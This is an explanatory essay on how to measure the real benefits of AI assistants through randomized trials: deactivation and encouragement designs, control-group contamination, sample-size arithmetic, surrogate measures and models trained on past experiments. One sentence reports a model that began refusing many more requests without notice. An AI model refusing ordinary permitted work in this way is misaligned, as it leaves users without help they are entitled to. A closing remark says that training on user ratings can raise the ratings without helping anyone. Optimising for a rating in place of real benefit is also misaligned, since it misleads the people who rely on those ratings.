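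Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Someone who has just given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel closer to people, or guess that the researchers hope so. The control group's day off does little to prevent this, because participants can easily tell one day from 14. But if people had given favorable answers to every question, their reported mood should have improved too, and it didn't.

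The payments may have affected who finished. People in the 14-day group got $80 for complying, while those in the one-day control group got $5.71. The final main survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out because the bonus was small were busy and sociable, those left in the one-day group would be lonelier than average. Comparing each person with their own first answers removes part of this problem, and a reweighted analysis gave similar results. Neither can rule out that the people who left would have changed differently over the two weeks than those who stayed.

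The experiment also included only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using ChatGPT. Of the 7,900 people the researchers screened, 2,895 would. Someone who wouldn't stop for less than $200 a week probably gets more from ChatGPT, or at least thinks so, but isn't in the data. As in METR's trial, we therefore learn least about the people who rely on an assistant most.

The researchers also didn't measure what people got done. They found no significant change in hours worked, and their figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.1. But people could work the same hours and finish less. An assistant that doubled someone's output and made them slightly lonelier could produce these results, so we can't determine from the experiment whether that person was better off with ChatGPT or without it.

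Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who replied. They also said they were using AI less, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference. The loneliness gap was no smaller after people had ChatGPT back, which is a little surprising, so the follow-up result may partly reflect who chose to reply.

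Even a perfect deactivation experiment measures the effect of losing an assistant, which can differ from the effect of never having had one. Several participants in the study by Oh and colleagues put tasks off until the four days were over, or accepted lower standards, such as less polished English in an email to a professor. One described himself as a developer who couldn't catch a bug. If assistants have weakened someone's skills, taking one away will make it look more valuable than it was when the person first adopted it. During a longer break, some of those skills and habits might come back, so the measured benefit could shrink over the weeks.

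### Persuading people instead of stopping them

Researchers can use an encouragement design, which leaves everyone free to use the assistant or not. They randomly choose some people to receive an invitation, a discount or a reminder to use it. The encouragement changes how many people use the assistant, and researchers can work out the assistant's effect by comparing outcomes between people who were encouraged and people who weren't.

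Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people without an invitation use an assistant to prepare for an exam, and 60% of people with one do. The invited group scores one point higher on average. Out of every 100 people, 40 would use the assistant whether or not they got an invitation, and 40 wouldn't use it either way. The invitation changes nothing for those 80. The other 20 use the assistant only if invited. If it changes their scores by an average of *e* points, the difference between the two groups is:

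0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × *e* + 0.4 × 0 = 1

So *e* is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points. More generally:

effect on the people the invitation moved = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in share using the assistant

Dividing the one-point difference by the difference in the share of people using the assistant gives 1 ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = 5 points. The one-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect of the invitation. The five-point effect applies only to people who started using the assistant because they were invited.

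The calculation is valid only if chance decides who gets an invitation, the invitation changes how many people use the assistant, and it affects scores in no other way. If the email included revision tips that raised every recipient's score by half a point, only the other half point would come from the assistant. Its true effect would be 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 points, but the researchers would report 5 points. This kind of error grows as the change in use gets smaller.

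The estimate also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the invitation asks. Suppose that for every 100 people invited, 25 start using the assistant because of the email and gain 5 points each, but five existing users are annoyed by the email, stop using the assistant, and lose 10 points each. The share of people using the assistant rises by 20 percentage points, and the average score rises by (25 × 5 − 5 × 10) ÷ 100 = 0.75 points. The estimated benefit is therefore 0.75 ÷ 0.2 = 3.75 points, which is less than the actual benefit to either group. The last assumption is that one person's invitation doesn't affect anybody else's score, which fails if invited students share what they learn.

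In the example, the result doesn't apply to the 40 people who already rely on the assistant, because a discount can't persuade someone to start using a tool they already use every day. To find out whether the assistant benefits such people, researchers have to encourage them to stop using it, for instance by inviting a random group of staff to work without AI on Fridays.

A deactivation experiment is also an encouragement of this kind, because participants can still use AI. In the 14-day group, 81% of those who completed the final survey stayed off AI completely. If the others got no benefit from their partial break, the fall in loneliness among those who complied would be about 0.10 ÷ 0.81, or 0.12. The true figure is probably slightly lower, because someone who stops for ten days and then opens ChatGPT has still had most of a break.

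### Secret use and help from colleagues

Cheating in the control group usually makes an assistant look less useful than it is. If an assistant raises scores by ten points but 30% of the control group uses it anyway, the measured difference is seven. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the difference in use between the groups, 7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 10, but only if they know about the cheating. In the deactivation experiment, the software could detect ChatGPT messages from any device. If someone used a different assistant on a phone, Zhao and colleagues would know only if that person admitted it.

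Some researchers avoid the problem by letting participants use other AI, as Bono and Xu did in their trial with IT administration tasks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) describes a later trial of another AI tool for administrators that did the same. Both trials therefore measured only what each tool added to other AI.

People in a control group can follow the rules and still benefit from the assistant. If a programmer without an assistant asks a colleague who has one for help, the assistant helps them both and the difference between them shrinks. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes an online platform's test of a way to get people to share things. The effect on whether people came back within seven days was indistinguishable from noise when the platform randomly assigned each user separately, but a clear gain appeared when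 it randomly assigned whole clusters of connected users. In a workplace trial of an assistant, the clusters would be teams.

Some features need two people. If an assistant summarises a shared chat, it has to stay off whenever either person is in the control group, so even people who are supposed to have it will sometimes go without. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) works out by how much. Let *f* be the share of users in a permanent holdout and *p* the share of the remaining users in the experiment, half of whom don't get the feature. People who are meant to have it then do so in this share of their chats:

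(1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*/2)

If *f* is 10% and *p* is 20%, that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The researchers would divide the measured effect by 0.81, as in an encouragement design.

Deactivation also affects people outside the study, whom researchers do not survey. When a participant asks her brother instead of ChatGPT for help, he may enjoy the call or lose half an hour of work.

### Who pays for the control group

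Companies have a financial reason not to withhold a product they sell. Johnson and colleagues describe how reluctant advertisers were to withhold ads from a control group. Splitting users equally between the ad and control groups gives the most precise estimate, but in 25 experiments at Yahoo the control group averaged only about a third of users, and one advertiser elsewhere wanted less than 2%. An AI company would lose more by withholding its assistant than advertisers lose by withholding a few ads. If it withheld the assistant from 100,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, it would have to refund $2 million a month, and some of those subscribers would move to a rival and never return.

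Rival assistants also distort the comparison. OpenAI can turn off ChatGPT for a random group of users, but it can't stop them from switching to Claude or Gemini. Its holdout would then measure how much better ChatGPT is than the assistant they use instead, and could easily find no effect even if both were extremely useful. With participants' consent, independent researchers can block every assistant at once, as Zhao and colleagues tried to do.

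Researchers also need that agreement for ethical reasons. Oh and colleagues expected that losing chatbots at work might cause stress, and told participants that they could quit at any time. Participants did find it frustrating: one worked overtime because finding material took longer, and another said she wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. It is reasonable to ask this of most people for a few days, especially if they are paid, but it would be wrong to ask it of a blind man who uses an assistant to read his post, or of someone who turns to one in a crisis. A trial that rightly excludes these people can't measure what may be some of the largest benefits.

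People can't object to secret withholding if they haven't noticed it. Hiding a search summary for two weeks seems harmless, and participants in that experiment had agreed to install the extension and share their browsing. Silently removing warnings about drug interactions from a medical assistant would be indefensible unless there were real doubt about whether the warnings helped.

The easiest time to form a control group is before a launch, when nobody relies on the product yet. In autumn 2024 the Washington Post tested an AI answer above its own search results before releasing it to the public. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that 10,922 readers got the answer and 26,639 got ordinary results, with both drawn from the same articles. The newspaper varied the share of readers who got the answer from day to day, so researchers had to adjust for when each person joined.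 No reader lost anything they were used to, and the test delayed the release by only a few weeks. A company testing a new assistant this way could pay a small group to wait several months longer, to see whether the benefit lasts once everyone else relies on the assistant.

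## How large must a trial be, and can cheaper measures stand in for it?

A company that wants to know whether its assistant improves people's job applications could run a trial with 50 people or with 5,000. If the trial is too small, the company will probably miss a modest benefit and may wrongly conclude that there isn't one. Making the trial larger than necessary wastes money and withholds the assistant from more people.

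### The sample-size rule

Suppose researchers put *n* people in each of two groups, give one group the assistant and compare the average scores. Let *d* be the true effect in standard deviation units. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, show that the test statistic *t*, which is the measured difference divided by its standard error, will on average be:

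*t* = *d* × √(*n*/2)

By convention, a result is statistically significant at the 5% level if *t* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. That would happen in only one trial in 20 if the assistant did nothing. Chance makes *t* vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 1, so for 80% of trials to get above 1.96, its average has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. That 80% is the trial's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Solving for *n* gives:

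*n* = 2 × 2.80² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.4 takes about 100 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.1, a quarter of the size, takes 16 times as many, or about 1,600. If only half of the people offered the assistant use it, and the rest get no benefit, the average effect of the offer falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and each group needs about 6,300 people.

Many AI trials are much smaller than that. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two groups of 55, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more.

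*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when they have no better estimate. For new claims, it also recommends a stricter threshold that allows a false alarm once in 200 trials instead of once in 20. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 26.6, so detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 300 people per group instead of 175.

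Testing whether an assistant helps beginners more than experts takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The effect for each group is estimated from only half the participants, which doubles its random error (measured as variance), and subtracting one group's effect from the other's doubles the error again.

### Getting more from each participant

Much of the variation in people's scores comes from differences in their skill at the task rather than from the assistant. If researchers measure everyone's skill before the trial and adjust for it, they need only 1 − *r*² times as many people, where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later scores. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number. They have to measure skill before assigning anyone to a group, because the assignment could otherwise affect the measurement.

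Measuring the outcome several times also helps. If scores from different weeks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four weeks cuts the required sample size by about 38%. Each additional week helps less, and the total reduction can never exceed half.

Observing each person both with and without the assistant reduces the required sample size the most. With the same correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 800 people in total instead of 3,100. This works only if using the assistant on one task doesn't change how the person does the next, which is a poor assumption when people are learning.

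Randomising whole teams increases the number of people a trial needs. Colleagues tend to resemble each other, so ten people in one team provide less information than ten strangers. If 10% of the variation in scores is between teams of ten, the trial needs 1.9 times as many people as one that randomises individuals. Randomising teams may still be worthwhile if colleagues would otherwise share the assistant's help with people in the control group.

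### Why small trials exaggerate

Suppose an assistant's true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and a trial has 100 people in each group. The standard error is about 0.14, so a result is significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.28 in either direction. The trial has about an 11% chance of producing a significant result, and any such result will be at least about 2.8 times the size of the true effect. About one in 28 significant results will point in the wrong direction.

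Lewis and Rao describe the same problem in advertising. The problem gets worse if researchers are more likely to publish significant results, because readers then see mostly the trials in which chance inflated the effect. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. If a published effect is twice the true one, researchers who plan a new trial around it will recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

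### Why ads need millions of people

An ad can be worth buying even if it changes almost nobody's behaviour. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent per person to show and brings in $30 of profit for each extra sale. It pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy.

They also work through a typical retail campaign, using median figures from 19 experiments. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, so a 25% return requires 35 cents of extra sales per person. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, so the effect is 0.35 ÷ 75, or 0.0047 standard deviations. The rule then gives about 720,000 people per group.

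That many people would show only that the ads had some effect. To distinguish a 25% return from breaking even, the advertiser has to detect a difference of 7 cents instead of 35, which takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million per group. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the paper, reports that the median confidence interval for the return in 25 large experiments was over 100 percentage points wide.

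Selection bias can easily far exceed effects this small. Lewis and Rao calculate that if people who see the half-cent ad are 10% likelier to buy anyway, the bias is 600 times the effect that would pay for the ad. They call this targeting "very modest", but their arithmetic requires a difference of ten percentage points, which is much larger than that description suggests. Even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would make the bias six times the effect.

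### Which benefits of an assistant are easy to detect

An assistant costs more than an ad, but it can also be worth its price without having a measurable effect. Someone who values an hour at $30 recovers a $20 monthly subscription by saving 40 minutes a month, about 0.4% of 160 working hours. If workers' output has a standard deviation of 20% of the average (an invented figure), the effect is about 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need 36,000 workers per group. If the assistant saved ten times as much time, 360 per group would be enough.

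Effects on a task that people do with the assistant are often far larger than this. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a random group of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI for tasks from their occupation. On tasks beyond their training, it raised their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. If the performance score runs from 0% to 100%, its standard deviation can't exceed 50 points, so about 60 people per group would have been enough to detect the gain.

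The table applies the rule to effects from trials already described. It treats each estimate as exact, though the true effects may well be smaller.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of a business reply written with AI, less-educated Argentinians | 1.24 | 10 |
| Unaided test a week after studying with AI, Middlebury students | 0.27 | 215 |
| Loneliness after two weeks without AI | 0.10 | 1,600 |
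| Wellbeing two to three weeks after one conversation about a problem | 0.02 | 39,000 |

People produce the first outcome with the assistant's help, while loneliness and wellbeing depend on much else in their lives. The estimate in the last row was not distinguishable from zero, and tens of thousands of people would be a lot to recruit to confirm such a small effect.

Rare outcomes also require large trials. The diagnostic tool in Kenya may have prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take more than 10,000 patients per group, over twice as many as the trial had. It would take even more if researchers again assigned the tool to clinical officers instead of to individual patients.

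### Models change before the results arrive

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running.

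A model can also change without notice. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests while keeping the same name. If everyone in a trial gets such an update on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures a changing service instead of a single model. If some people get the update earlier than others, people assigned to the same treatment no longer all receive the same model.

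Developers could remedy this by giving researchers a fixed version for the whole trial, as the experts suggested and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. This makes sense for comparing two models. But a trial of what an assistant does for its users over six months should probably let the assistant update as usual, on the same day for all participants, and record the dates. Otherwise the trial may measure a model that hardly anyone still uses.

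The experts also wanted shared libraries of tasks, which would make each new trial cheaper to set up and easier to compare with earlier ones. They suggested using phased launches as well. A company often can't give everyone a new feature at once, and if who waits depends on server capacity or geography, the people waiting can serve as a control group at little extra cost.

METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year for AI safety testing, and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing several models at once adds little to the total. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as models came out. These ideas would suit trials of everyday benefit too, but *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that AI systems still change faster than trials can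 usually keep up with.

Some effects also take months to appear. One expert thought a complete beginner might get little from an assistant at first but succeed with it after six months of learning. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that some harms may emerge only after long use, or when the assistant is taken away. It recommends listing possible harms, such as loss of skill and over-reliance, in advance and looking for them in both groups.

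Social media gives some idea of how long effects take to appear. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining effect halves each month, a two-week test captures only about 29% of the total, and a three-month test about 88%. Effects can also fade. On Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

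### When a quick measure can replace a slow one

Waiting to see which cancer patients survive takes years, so researchers sometimes measure whether tumours shrink instead. An early measure used in this way is called a surrogate. It's a safe replacement if the treatment affects the later outcome only through the surrogate. Once researchers know someone's surrogate result, also knowing whether that person had the treatment should not help them predict the outcome any better.

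A single short-term measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. It uses earlier data to predict the long-term outcome from these measures, then compares the average prediction for the treated and control groups.

Suppose a school wants to know whether an assistant will help students pass an exam next summer. Records from earlier years suggest that each extra point on an unaided quiz goes with a 0.6-point higher chance of passing, and each extra weekly hour of study with a 2-point higher chance. In a short trial with the assistant, quiz scores rise by five points but study time falls by an hour. The predicted effect on the pass rate is:

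0.6 × 5 − 2 × 1 = +1 percentage point

The loss of study time cancels two-thirds of the gain suggested by the quiz. (The numbers are invented.)

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method: the trial assigns the assistant at random, the surrogates capture the assistant's whole effect on the outcome, and the link between surrogates and outcome is the same in the trial as in the earlier data. The school can guarantee only the random assignment.

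For example, the assistant might persuade students to skip revision classes in the spring, which would affect the exam but not the autumn quiz or study time. The earlier data can also mislead analysts because motivated students do well on both quizzes and exams. Part of the 0.6 therefore reflects motivation, and raising a student's quiz score may help less on the exam than the records suggest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes like this can lead analysts to overestimate the long-term effect. Analysts might even predict a gain where there is a loss, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

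AI assistants are especially likely to cause this problem because they can produce the surrogate themselves. Before chatbots, a student with good practice scores had usually learned the material. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, so an index built from earlier students' practice scores would have wrongly predicted higher exam scores. Polished prose, finished code and confident explanations may also become worse evidence of a person's skill once an assistant can supply them.

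Surrogate indexes have worked in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates made with an index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. The researchers also used the index to choose which customers to target. Sigerson and colleagues note that the results were similar to those from targeting based on the true long-term outcome, but that the test comparing the two had little statistical power.

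The experts consulted generally preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to ones learned from ordinary records. But this requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few platforms have enough. Even a good surrogate can stop working once a company tries to raise it. One expert gave the example of using engagement after seven days to predict engagement after 60 days, then sending users a notification every seven days. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

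### Progress on the steps without finishing the job

Researchers often break a long job into steps because progress on a step is easier to detect than completion of the job. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended this for complex tasks. But the trial with laboratory beginners shows why progress on steps may not be a good stand-in for completion.

People with AI tended to get further through the individual tasks, but only four of 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have taken about 320 people per group.

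An invented example shows how such results can arise. Suppose a job has six steps. AI raises the chance of getting through each of the first five from 80% to 90%, but everyone has only a 10% chance on the last. The share who finish is then:

without AI: 0.8⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 3.3%

with AI: 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 5.9%

Researchers would need about 200 people per group attempting an early step to detect the improvement on it, but about 1,000 per group to detect the difference in completion. Someone who saw only the results for the early steps would expect many more people to finish. AI increases the share who finish in this example, but it may or may not have done so in the laboratory.

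Over the course of the trial, participants with AI also came to think it helped less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

The result applies to models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit, but accurate advice is only a surrogate for whether participants finish the job.

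### Learning from trials how to read cheap measures

A company can't run a trial for every task and user, but it can use the trials it does run to learn how well its cheaper measures stand in for a trial. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) does this for advertising. The paper's April 2026 version uses 2,226 randomised ad experiments at Meta.

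Gordon and colleagues use each experiment as one training example for a prediction model. Its inputs are facts known before the campaign, such as its budget and the advertiser's industry, and results available afterwards, such as how many people saw the ad, clicked and bought. The model learns to predict the effect that the experiment measured. It can then estimate the effect of campaigns that had no control group.

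Last-click attribution, which credits a sale to the last ad clicked, is useful in this model despite its bias. In travel, it credited ads with about twice as many sales per dollar as they caused, compared with 1.5 times in retail and 1.2 times in online commerce. A model trained on enough experiments can learn how much to discount the figure in each industry. Methods that used Facebook's detailed records about individual users had failed to recover the true effects in 663 earlier experiments, but those methods were not trained on experimental results.

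The predictions accounted for 88% of the variation between campaigns in extra sales or other conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for last-click figures taken at face value. The improvement in decisions was smaller. If an advertiser judges a campaign by whether its return passes a set threshold, the predictions led to a different decision from the experiment in 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for last-click figures.

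The model also needs many experiments. The table shows the share of the variation it explained when Gordon and colleagues trained it on fewer.

| Experiments used for training | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37% |
| 400 | 72% |
| 1,600 | 81% |
| Full data set | 88% |

Accuracy dropped to 72% for advertisers that were not in the model's training data. A model trained on 2019 campaigns explained 60% of the variation in 2020, compared with 81% for one trained on other campaigns from 2020. The pandemic may explain part of that second drop, but Gordon and colleagues recommend continually adding new experiments regardless. Moakler works at Meta, and the other two used to work there part-time and now hold posts at Amazon, which uses a version of the method.

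Gordon and colleagues think the approach could work outside advertising. For an AI assistant, each example could be a trial of one kind of task with one kind of user, such as first-year students learning statistics. The model would learn to use the ratings, users' own estimates of time saved, conversation logs and return visits to predict the effect on a proper outcome measure, such as an unaided test or a correctly completed form.

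Suppose programmers say an assistant saves them 60 minutes per bug but trials find a saving of 15, while people writing formal letters say it saves them 20 minutes per letter and trials find 16. If users later report saving 40 minutes, the company should predict a real saving of about 32 minutes for a new kind of letter but about ten for a new kind of bug.

Several hundred small trials may be affordable. Paying 200 people $20 each to do a short task costs $4,000, so 400 such trials would cost $1.6 million in payments, less than the whole cost of the laboratory trial. But each would have a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, making it much less precise than Meta's experiments, which each had at least a million people in the test group. Short paid tasks would also do little to help the model predict effects on loneliness, careers or lasting skills. Measuring those effects would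 require longer trials, and there would be fewer of them, so the predictions would be much less certain.

New assistants could make such a model out of date faster than new ad campaigns did. A company that trains its next assistant on users' ratings may raise the ratings without helping anyone more, and the old discount would then be too small. The company would have to repeat some trials after each major update and check the model's predictions against the results before relying on the model.
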